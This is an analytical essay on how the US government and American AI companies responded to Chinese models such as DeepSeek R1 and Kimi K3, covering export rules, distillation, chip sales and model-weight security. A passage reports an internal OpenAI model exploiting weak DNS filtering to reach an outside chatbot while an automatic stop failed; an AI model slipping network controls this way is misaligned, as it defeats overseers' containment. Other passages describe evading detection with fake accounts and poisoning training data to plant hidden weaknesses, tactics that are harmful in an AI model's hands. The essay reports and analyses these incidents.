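The timing of the remote-access rule had more to do with a scandal at Nvidia than with K3. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped provide restricted chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the rule came out three days later. (Nvidia's board reinstated him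 on 23 November, after Trump lobbied it.) *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

The rule came 17 days after the newspaper report, which is very little time to write a rule covering rented computing, exports to five countries and the design of advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes some of the changes as generally anticipated, so officials had probably worked on parts of the rule already. Kratsios's July complaint about Moonshot was partly about computing power in Thailand, one of the five countries. K3 may have helped shape the rule, but without the scandal it would probably have come later, if at all.

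The Megaspeed listing has a similar history. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. The listing came about a year later, 25 days after the newspaper report.

### Companies and governments side by side

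This table puts both episodes together. The number in brackets is the number of days after the Chinese model's release.

| Episode and stage | Companies | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| R1: statement | Altman calls R1 impressive (7) | Trump's "wake-up call" (7); AI Action Plan (184) |
| R1: commitment | Altman promises free users o3-mini (3) | Virginia's governor signs a device ban (22); Washington restricts H20 sales (79) |
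| R1: delivery | o3-mini comes out (11); OpenAI publishes gpt-oss (197) | Military network agency blocks DeepSeek (8); DeepSeek removal order takes effect (550) |
| R1: effect on the gap | None that anyone has isolated | None that anyone has isolated |
| K3: statement | Huang defends open models (8) | Kratsios's accusation and Bessent's threat (6); joint advisory (54) |
| K3: commitment | OpenAI announces price cuts (14); Anthropic cancels its price rise (25) | Commerce releases the remote-access rule (122) |
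| K3: delivery | OpenAI's lower prices apply (14); Meta releases Muse Glimmer (25) | Rule takes effect (126); Entity List additions (130) |
| K3: effect on the gap | Safeguards against distillation slow Chinese developers (reported by 134) | Rule threatens further delays (reported by 134) |

Governments talked first and companies acted first after K3, but not after R1. After K3, Washington spoke eight days before companies cut prices, but took 112 days longer than OpenAI to put anything into force that affected Moonshot. After R1, Altman promised free users o3-mini four days before Trump said anything, and the military blocked DeepSeek before o3-mini was available.

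One apparent exception after K3 is the order removing DeepSeek, which the Homeland Security secretary signed on 24 July, six days before OpenAI's price cuts. It is much better understood as a very late response to R1 than as a quick response to K3, because it named DeepSeek rather than K3's developer and rested on a recommendation that other agencies had made after their own review.

Some of the steps taken by both companies and governments may not have been caused by K3. OpenAI was already considering steep price cuts in June, before K3, and the Nvidia scandal determined the date of the November rule. The steps that most clearly would not have happened without K3 are the White House accusation, Bessent's threat and the joint test of the model, all by governments. They are also among the steps in the table least likely to change which country has the better models.

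The last row matters most for the country's position. Reuters reported on 27 November, in the article carried by The Business Times, that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter attributed part of the delay to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Another said the same safeguards had slowed Moonshot. The companies' defences therefore seem to have had an effect before the government's new rule did, though OpenAI and Anthropic were protecting their own products and had started before K3.

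The rule could have a larger effect later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but internally it expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 might then come out around the middle of 2027 instead of January. If American companies kept to their own schedules, their lead over Moonshot would grow by about half a year. All of this comes from unnamed people. To avoid the delay, Moonshot has tried to rent more computing power in Europe, where the rule also applies above the threshold, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It has also started distilling models from Google and Meta now that Anthropic's and OpenAI's are harder to copy.

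### What sets a government's speed

Legal authority partly explains how quickly governments moved. An agency can block an app on its own network in days, and a governor can sign an order within weeks. The 2018 purchasing law let Washington act without asking Congress, but the department first needed a recommendation from a council of agencies and a review.

A new rule normally takes longer, because an agency publishes a proposal, collects comments and then writes a final version. The Bureau of Industry and Security avoided most of this in November by issuing an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public comments on it. That saved months, but it may have made the rule easier to challenge.

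*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, notes the bureau's earlier advice that selling computing power was not an export and so fell outside its rules. The bureau had also urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control such services. If a court agrees with the bureau's earlier view, restricting access without a new law may prove slower than going through Congress.

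New laws and new money usually take longest. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for advanced AI its top recommendation, and AI companies have since been building with their own money. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers, threatened American networks. Phone companies, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and years later Congress had to pay to have it removed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recounts this history and argues that the same could happen with Chinese AI models.

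But legal procedure doesn't explain most of the delay. An advisory needs no new law, rule or budget. Officials were considering one on Chinese AI developers in 2025, but they didn't publish one until September 2026, and it was narrower. A panel of agencies had approved DeepSeek's listing by June 2026, but the administration chose not to go ahead. In both cases the government could have acted within weeks, but the people in charge disagreed or had other priorities.

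Some of the disagreement was about the economy, as the officials who stopped the 2025 measures worried about innovation. Several of them, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the time K3 came out, and Axios reports that the idea of a ban then regained support. A ban still wasn't adopted, which suggests that personnel changes alone were not enough to bring one about.

Departments can also disagree with each other. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually say that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue this one. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department imposed export controls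 on two Anthropic models so abruptly that the company shut off access for everyone.

Diplomacy slowed the government further. The administration held back the DeepSeek listing to avoid friction with Beijing, and the industry expected it to wait again for Xi's visit. Companies don't normally have to weigh diplomacy before cutting prices. But the government's caution may have been sensible, since its dealings with China also involve tariffs, other trade and military tensions. Judging it only by how quickly it responded to an AI model counts these trade-offs as delay.

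### Where officials get their warning

Officials can respond to an advance only if they know about it, and they rely heavily on companies to tell them. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said the company had told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council and people from the Department of Energy, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. The Washington Times, in an AI-assisted summary of its own reporting, wrote that officials were caught off guard when DeepSeek became the first developer outside the United States to reproduce OpenAI's advance in reasoning.

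OpenAI's estimate of its lead may not have been far wrong. It released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and R1 followed 130 days later, a little over four months. OpenAI presumably had o1 working before the preview, so its real lead was longer. The officials' mistake may have been to treat four to six months as a comfortable lead, when a new Entity List entry or a purchasing order could easily take longer.

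OpenAI also had an interest in what it told the government. A firm can give the government a reason to leave it alone by saying it is ahead, or a reason to restrict its rivals by saying it is about to fall behind. This doesn't mean that OpenAI misled anyone. On the day Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's, although a firmer accusation would have helped his company.

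Officials depend on companies even more for evidence of distillation, because the traces are mostly in the companies' records of accounts and prompts. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot in February 2026, seven months before the government's advisory. In September the company reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its models. By asking companies to share more intelligence, the agencies acknowledged that no single organisation, including the government, sees the whole pattern.

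The government has some sources of its own. Customs records, export licences and intelligence can help it trace chips, and Kratsios's claim about servers in Thailand probably came from such sources. CAISI can test a model once it is public, and the quick assessment of K3 it did with the British institute gave officials a view of the model that didn't come from a competitor.

Tests and company reports both mainly cover released models. In June 2026, before K3, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Chinese and Japanese developers had caught up faster than intelligence agencies had expected. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese might well have better systems they were keeping private. If so, even a company that follows its rivals closely could give Washington a confident but wrong estimate of its lead.

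## Whether a company's reply adds to its country's power

American companies had already cut prices and released new models before any US government measure against Moonshot took effect. Whether this made the United States stronger is less clear, because a country's strength can mean two different things.

### National power and state power

In the decades after its Civil War, the United States grew into perhaps the richest country in the world, yet its governments turned down most chances to expand their influence abroad. In *From Wealth to Power*, a 1998 study of that period, Zakaria explains this by separating national power from state power. National power is all of a country's resources, above all its people and economy, while state power is the part the government can extract for its own purposes. American presidents and secretaries of state tried repeatedly to turn the country's wealth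 into influence, but they had a tiny bureaucracy and could get little money or manpower from the states or the public. The federal government grew in the 1880s and 1890s, mostly to cope with the pressures of industrialisation, and expansion abroad followed.

Rose (1998), in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, gave the name "neoclassical realism" to the work of Zakaria and several others. Like other realists, they think a country's relative material power sets the limits of its foreign policy. They add that leaders have to notice a change in that power and then get resources out of their own society, and may fail at either.

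In *State building for future wars*, Taliaferro (2006) applies the idea to internal balancing, which is closer to the case of a rival's AI advance than Zakaria's question about expansion. He argues that countries under outside pressure copy the leading states' methods at different speeds because their governments differ in how well they can extract and mobilise resources, which depends on their institutions and on nationalism and ideology.

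"Toward a Realist Theory of State Action" (1989), by Michael Mastanduno, David Lake and John Ikenberry, distinguishes extraction from mobilisation. A government extracts resources when it taxes or requisitions them. It mobilises them when it gets the economy to produce more of what the government needs, by running industries itself or by offering firms subsidies and other inducements. A company that launches a better model in response to a foreign one adds to its country's power. But the government hasn't extracted anything yet, and unless it encouraged the launch, it hasn't mobilised anything either.

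### The case for counting it as balancing

The argument that a private response still counts as balancing has three parts. The new capability is on home soil, where the government can reach it. Foreign customers help pay for the next model. The armed forces can buy the result.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that the US government can buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent, as it did when it awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each. Defence contractors already make many of its military systems.

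*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, says it is plausible that companies now spend more on advanced AI than almost any country spends on military research and development. It concludes that governments "will gain access" to the results of an effort comparable in scale to their own defence research. Zakaria's distinction makes it uncertain whether, and how soon, they will gain that access.

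### Testing the three parts

Pruet and colleagues propose a measure called Compute Mobilization Latency, which is the time from a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose until that capacity is running. They warn that a country with a large but scattered stock of chips may get little help from it in a crisis against an adversary that has tied its computing more closely to its military.

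| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in company data centres | 5,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Share the government can redirect within a month | 2% | 20% |
| Chips it has after a month | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Share it can redirect within a year | 30% | 60% |
| Chips it has after a year | 1,500,000 | 900,000 |

Country A has more than three times as many chips, but its government has only a third as many to use for the first month and doesn't pull ahead until later in the year. A company's new data centre therefore helps its government much more in a long rivalry than in a short crisis. A model is easier to share than a chip because a government can run its own copy without taking the model away from anyone. But the government still needs chips to run the model, and usually the company's engineers to keep it working.

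The benefits of a company's model don't all stay in its home country. If firms in Germany and Japan can use a new American model on the day it comes out, American firms gain no advantage over them by using it. The United States still keeps the profits, the engineers' knowledge and some control over who gets access. Washington may be happy for allies to have the model, but Anthropic does not allow customers in China to use its models, so officially, at least, American users have access that Chinese users lack.

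When a company responds by cutting prices, revenue from abroad is the weakest part of the argument that its response adds to its country's power. Suppose an American company earns $1 billion a year, $400 million of it from foreign customers, and halves its prices to compete with a Chinese model. If its existing customers buy as much as before, it loses $500 million in revenue, including $200 million from abroad. New American customers bring in $150 million, but they used to buy from other American developers, so this only moves money within the country. Foreigners who were using Chinese models bring in another $100 million. More of the world now uses the company's products, but the country takes in $100 million less from abroad. The cut could still be the right decision if the company would otherwise have lost most of its foreign customers.

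A price cut might also help by getting more people at home to use AI. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, said that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. He compared them to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". But price is probably not what stops them. A military unit needs security approval, training and new procedures before it can use a commercial model for anything sensitive, so it may start months after civilians do. The company also sets conditions on use, and the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over such conditions in 2026.

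### What a release gives the rival

A company that publishes a model's weights gives them to everyone, including the rival's companies and army. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* points out that open weights let others adapt a model, study it closely and train their own models on its answers. American companies have benefited from this. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco firm behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building its latest product on an open Moonshot model. Moonshot's release added a little to American power in that case.

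Published methods save a competitor some failed experiments. Even a launch with almost no technical detail can help, because it proves that an approach works. OpenAI withheld most of the details of o1, and DeepSeek still followed with R1 about four months later.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, without access to the teacher's weights or published methods. The copier sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to give similar answers. In the simplest version, training lowers −ln *p*(*y*|*x*), where *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the student gives the teacher's answer *y* to the question *x*. For a single word, this penalty falls from about 3.0 to about 0.7 as the student's probability of producing the teacher's next word rises from 5% to 50%. Repeated over millions of answers, this moves the student towards the teacher's way of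 solving problems.

Answers that include a model's reasoning help copiers more than final answers alone. OpenAI accused users linked to Moonshot of running a campaign in July 2026 to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and found activity from more than 15,000 users, according to the Russian report *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (2026). After R1, OpenAI decided to show customers more of its models' reasoning, which probably also gave copiers better material.

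Copying on this scale can look like ordinary use. The Turkish site DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Çinli AI şirketlerine ağır suçlama* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot sent Claude about 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fake accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told O'Brien that separating such traffic from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

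Anthropic says that many of these requests came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought that Kimi was answering them. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* describes one customer who uploaded Chinese surveillance data, including video from cameras outside People's Liberation Army sites. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) describes a user with likely links to the Chinese army whose request Claude answered. An American model was therefore doing surveillance work for a Chinese user, while Anthropic could see Chinese surveillance data that the US government would have had to get from the company.

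### Did Kimi K3 learn from Fable?

Kratsios published no evidence for his claim that Moonshot had distilled Fable. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that he wrote that the company had used an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Moonshot had itself claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5, Gordon (2026) reported on launch day in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*.

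Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, replied that the company must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable had only gone public on 1 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his reply alongside experts who called the accusation political.

Fifteen days is certainly too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it might be enough to improve a nearly finished model, since a developer can add another model's answers after the main training run. The window may also have been longer, because Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 on 10 June, 36 days before K3 came out. Xian's date is probably when Anthropic restored access after the June export controls.

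Collecting the answers wouldn't have taken long either. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, or about 250,000 a day if they were evenly spread. Fifteen days at that rate would yield 3.75 million, more than the 3.4 million in Anthropic's whole February complaint against Moonshot (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). However, some of the 23 million may not have involved Fable. The 300,000 requests sent through fake accounts went mostly to Opus, an older line of Claude models.

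Tests of K3 also suggest that it learned from older models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, wrote the openings of K3's answers about its identity and let it finish them. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that K3 supplied dated product codes for Claude models, such as a November 2025 code for Opus 4.5. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *Moonshot, Revisited* that Greenblatt found K3 had learned from an older Claude model and not from frontier models like Fable 5.

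This is good evidence that Claude's output was in K3's training data, but it doesn't establish how it got there. Colville notes that anyone can find datasets on the website Hugging Face that purportedly contain Fable 5's answers and are meant for distillation, so older Claude answers may well circulate the same way. A pseudonymous commentator claims that K3 was already in internal testing by April or May, which would strengthen Moonshot's defence if confirmed.

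The most likely account is that K3 learned something from older Claude models and little or nothing from Fable before the launch. Colville cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that Moonshot would have had to do a lot of its own work even with distillation. Colville met three of the company's engineers in April and came away thinking they were probably capable of independent innovation, but warned that they were trying to charm their visitors.

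The effect on the balance of power depends on how quickly a rival learns from a release, not on whether copying a model's output is theft. The learning took about eight months if K3, a rival's flagship, learned from Opus 4.5, or a few weeks if it learned from Fable. Some of the experts quoted by Shen objected that the copying isn't theft, because nobody holds copyright in the output, though Anthropic's terms forbid the practice and fake accounts are hard to defend.

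The delay may be getting shorter. The Information, a technology news site, claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained newer models on GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian report. One of these models, an updated DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, came out on 17 October, 44 days after AFP reported the start of Astra's release. The Information relied on unnamed sources, and nobody has independently confirmed how well the new models perform.

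Companies can slow this copying. Anthropic says its latest defences have cut the data that copiers collect from Claude by 90–99%. It also designed Fable 5 to be less useful for building competing frontier models, without telling users when this happens. Such limits can make the product worse for honest researchers too. Keeping a model private would protect it best, but then it would earn nothing from foreign customers. The revenue and capability arguments for private balancing therefore conflict, because releasing a model helps fund the next one but also helps the rival catch up with the current one.

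### Countries with no frontier company

Only a few countries make frontier models. The others have Zakaria's problem in reverse, since their governments may be excellent at taxing and directing the economy but have no domestic frontier model to draw on. When K3 came out, these countries had no company of their own that could respond with a better model. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Alphabet, an American company, owns the lab and can decide when to release its models and what to charge for them.

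These countries depend on access to other people's models, and the form of access determines how easily they can lose it.

| How a country gets a model | Who can end its access | What it has left |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribes to a foreign service | The supplier or the supplier's government, within a day | Its own data and prompts |
| Downloads open weights | Nobody, for copies it already has | A model that gradually falls behind |
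| Trains its own on imported chips | The chip exporter's government, for new chips | The chips and models it already has |

Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed subscribers how suddenly they could lose access. Open weights are safer, but only for a while. If Chinese developers stopped publishing them, a country that couldn't improve the models itself would fall another month behind every month. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates the gap at four to seven months, so after a year it would be 16 to 19 months.

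Competition between American and Chinese companies still helps these countries in the meantime by giving them lower prices and a choice of supplier. These countries could also ally with one that has frontier companies, which Waltz would call external balancing. Pruet and colleagues think the outlook depends on how much computing power the most important capabilities turn out to need. If they need far more than anyone has yet invested in, only the United States and perhaps China could afford it, and other countries might become militarily irrelevant without some kind of international agreement.

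### If the balance shifts anyway

One reply is that a company's motives, and even its government's plans, don't matter if its country ends up stronger. OpenAI's reasons for cutting prices or releasing a model would then be irrelevant. Waltz's theory supports this view. He compared international politics to a market, in which firms that only want profit can produce an outcome none of them intended, and he thought balances of power could form in the same way. As Rose explains, the theory is about the outcomes of states' interactions, not the details of each state's behaviour.

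That answers the objection about motives but not the one about extraction. In *Neoclassical realism, the state, and foreign policy*, Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman accept that outcomes generally mirror the distribution of power over the long term, but think the policies states choose in the shorter term are rarely efficient or predictable from that distribution alone. The American case fits both claims, since the country's wealth in the 1870s and 1880s eventually became world influence once the government could draw on it.

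A frontier model does not keep its value for decades the way farms, railways and steel mills do. If a company's model gives its country an eight-month lead, and the government needs two years to put the model to military use, the lead will be gone before the government can use it. The company would have to keep producing leads, or the government would have to learn to use each one much faster. The lasting gains from a private response are probably the data centres, the engineers and the habit of using AI across the economy.

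A rival government may respond to a company's advance before knowing how much of that advance the state can use. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that mastered the board game Go. The research found that Chinese military researchers treated private companies' capabilities as an extension of American state power. If the Chinese government sees an American product launch the same way, it may respond as though the United States had become stronger, even if the Pentagon can't use the product yet.

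## Where company incentives and national goals part

When a company decides what to build, whom to sell to or how well to guard its models, it weighs its own costs against its own revenue. Many of the consequences are externalities, meaning they fall on other people. If an AI company lets a foreign army steal its best model, it loses some business, but the rest of the country may lose a military advantage that nobody was paying the company to protect.

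### When a good needs the state's attention

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, use externalities to work out which goods are "strategic", meaning that they need attention from the highest levels of government. They multiply three factors:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is a good's economic or military usefulness. Externality is how far companies, or separate branches of the armed forces, will neglect the good if left to themselves. Nationalization here means how far the gain or harm goes to one nation and not to its rivals, rather than public ownership.

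Because the formula multiplies its factors, a good that scores near zero on any of them isn't strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy one, so the state has nothing to correct. Basic science brings benefits no company can capture, but they spread abroad and help rivals too. Ding and Dafoe think even nuclear weapons may score low on externality, since governments already take full account of their effects.

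Ding and Dafoe describe three ways private decisions go wrong. Some industries, such as aircraft engines, are so hard to enter that companies invest too little without support. Some goods, such as railways in the nineteenth century, bring benefits across the economy that their builders can't charge for. And some goods come from so few suppliers that an enemy could cut them off, as Britain did in the First World War when its blockade stopped Germany importing Chilean nitrates for explosives. AI has all three problems. They consider the benefits across the economy the most important of the three, although governments have concentrated on the supply of chips.

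The formula is for sorting cases, and nobody has defined units for its factors. Ding and Dafoe also warn that calling something strategic doesn't justify intervening in it, because wasteful spending and lobbying for favours can do more harm than the original problem.

### A security upgrade nobody buys

Suppose a foreign intelligence service might steal a company's best model. The theft would cost the company $600 million in lost business and the rest of the country $2 billion. A $100 million security upgrade would lower the chance of theft by ten percentage points, saving the company $60 million and the rest of the country $200 million on average.

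The company doesn't buy the upgrade because it would lose $40 million, even though the country as a whole would gain $160 million. A subsidy of just over $40 million would change the company's decision. So would making it liable for more than a fifth of the $200 million in harm to others, since a fifth would cover the company's loss. The government could also order the upgrade and leave the company with the loss.

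The company knows what the upgrade costs and roughly how much a theft would reduce its sales. The $200 million is much harder to estimate. Officials may have to ask the company for help, and a company that hopes for a subsidy has a strong incentive to estimate high.

Competition can make the problem worse. If the spies can steal an equally good model from a second company, one company's upgrade saves the country nothing. Both companies would have to upgrade, spending a total of $200 million to save themselves $120 million and the country $200 million. Even a company that put the country first would waste its money by upgrading unless its competitor upgraded too.

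### Selling chips to the rival

Nvidia earns as much from a chip it sells in Shanghai as from one it sells in Texas at the same price. If the chip in Shanghai helps a Chinese developer catch up, the harm falls on American AI companies and perhaps on the armed forces.

Jensen Huang argues that refusing to sell chips to China would harm the United States more than selling them. He said that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Ding and Dafoe discuss a similar trade-off for chipmaking machines, a market in which American firms then had about half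 of world sales. Withholding the machines puts pressure on China, but European and Japanese suppliers could pick up the lost sales and become stronger.

The arrangement to sell the H200 to Chinese developers infuriated the China hawks, who wanted to deny those developers computing power. Some American AI developers agreed with the hawks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025, just after R1's release, that export controls had become even more important. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips, so his position suits his company's commercial interests, just as Huang's suits Nvidia's.

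The US government tried to serve both company interests and national goals. Under the rule it published in January 2026, sales of the H200 to China could not reduce supply to American customers, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips. Eligible H200s also faced a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States on their way to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

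The tariff resembles the tax economists recommend for polluters, because it raises the cost of a sale that harms others. But nobody seems to have derived the 25% rate from an estimate of that harm. A government that collects money on each sale also gains a reason to allow more of them, though the sums here were small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, or about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Even if the tariff had applied to all those sales, it would have raised about $600 million.

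China bought few of the chips that Washington allowed it to buy. Around 600,000 H200s, six times as many chips as xAI's first Colossus cluster had, were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Beijing restricts these imports because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese processors. This supports Huang's premise that buying American chips would hold back Chinese chipmakers, since Chinese officials apparently believe it too. But it also means American sales can't hold them back much, because Beijing won't let enough chips in.

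The evidence on denying chips to China is also mixed. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that November's rule against remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The article also describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese open models suggesting that developers had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. So Chinese developers seem to have got around the controls, but a major Chinese buyer still expects tighter ones to hurt Chinese companies.

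On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, although Washington still allowed it. She gave no reason, but Nvidia was probably protecting its reputation. The halt came days after the scandal that led Huang to resign, and Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls the same day. Harvey Jones, the board's chair, said the next chief executive would have to handle these issues "very carefully", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia has not said whether the halt is temporary or permanent.

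Kress also weakened the argument that Nvidia needs sales to China to pay for its research. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. Kress replied that Nvidia would lose no revenue because demand for its newest chips exceeds supply. If she is right, Nvidia doesn't need Chinese customers to fund its research, at least for now. The case for selling then rests on Huang's claim about Chinese chipmakers, which would take years to test.

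### Protecting model weights

A model's weights are files, and somebody who copies them gets nearly the whole product without paying for the training, and can remove the safeguards. The company that trained the model may lose little, because a thief who wants to stay hidden can't sell the model openly to the company's customers. A foreign army could still use it. Theft of weights is therefore quite close to the invented example, since the company's loss is modest and the public's is larger.

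In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, assessed what it would take to protect the weights. They found 38 ways an attacker could get at them, including bribing staff and breaking into the building. They also set out five levels of security, defined by the attackers each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states when theft is their top priority. They concluded that nobody could reach the highest level at the time, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

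Developers don't normally publish what they spend on protecting weights, so outsiders can't compare their budgets with what is needed, but their published standards give a rough idea. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a stricter standard for its Claude Opus 4 model, with more than 100 security measures, including limits on how much data could leave its network. The standard aimed to stop most attackers but excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic reasoned that its model would not add much to what such states could already do. That may have been correct for Opus 4, but the standard left out the attackers that governments worry about most.

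Companies also decide whom to tell about a security breach. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the previous year and taken details about the company's technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems that held its models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and it did not inform the FBI. OpenAI may have been right, but an intelligence agency would have been better able to check.

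A failure at OpenAI went in the other direction, from inside the network to the outside. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 an internal model exploited weak filtering of DNS, the internet's address book, to consult an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later. But an automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI has since added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the connection.

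The incident shows that a leading developer had less control over what left its network than it had thought. It doesn't show that anyone could have taken the weights, because copying a frontier model takes far more data than sending a question to a chatbot. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research later found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. OpenAI considers its new protections sufficient but accepts that future models may find other gaps.

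The national loss from theft is arguably smaller than it looks. If open models are only four to seven months behind, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimates, a thief gets a model only months before he could download a comparable one for free. A company could fairly say that this doesn't justify the security of a nuclear laboratory. The argument is weaker for a model with unusual hacking skills, which might do serious damage in a few months, and it fails if open models fall further behind.

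### Security arguments against competitors

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, allowing developers everywhere, including in the United States, to use, copy and modify them (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). American companies were already lobbying Washington about Chinese open models, and both sides claimed to be protecting the country.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep the weights of their best models private, pressed for restrictions on Chinese competitors, citing national security, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Decoder. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies, both preparing to go public, would persuade the White House and lock in their market position. They organised a response through private messages and calls, arguing that open models speed up innovation and cyber defence. Nvidia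 also founded an alliance for open security tools, which over 230 members eventually joined. Christopher Padilla, who used to work at the Commerce Department, called the dispute a "cage fight" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

OpenAI denied opposing openness, telling the Times that open and closed models both had a role and that China's progress with open models was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. The Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, which are on opposite sides of the debate, over copyright. Anthropic declined to comment. Its public complaint was about copying, and its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called illicit distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage", according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

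Every company's position matched its business. Restrictions on foreign models would have removed some of the cheapest competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and K3 needs a lot of them. But Nvidia's interest has a limit, since Feng reports that Alibaba and Huawei had already adapted their own chips to run K3. A group of 179 start-ups, which would have borne the cost of restrictions, wrote to the administration that denying them foreign models would be "a tax on intelligence".

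A company's motive doesn't make its argument wrong, but it does make evidence from people with nothing to sell more valuable. The security agencies' September advisory supported the claim that Chinese developers were copying American models on a large scale. But the British and American test institutes found in July that K3's hacking skills were well behind those of the leading models, which made an emergency ban harder to justify. On this evidence, the case for stopping covert copying is much stronger than the case for stopping Americans from using Chinese models.

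Ding and Dafoe suggest a better security reason for caution, which they call the "poisoned chalice". An adversary who supplies a component can tamper with it, for example by poisoning an AI model's training data to leave a hidden weakness to exploit later. It is hard to prove that a downloaded model is free of such a weakness. This would justify keeping Chinese models out of power stations and weapons, but it is a much weaker reason to keep them out of a holiday-booking site.

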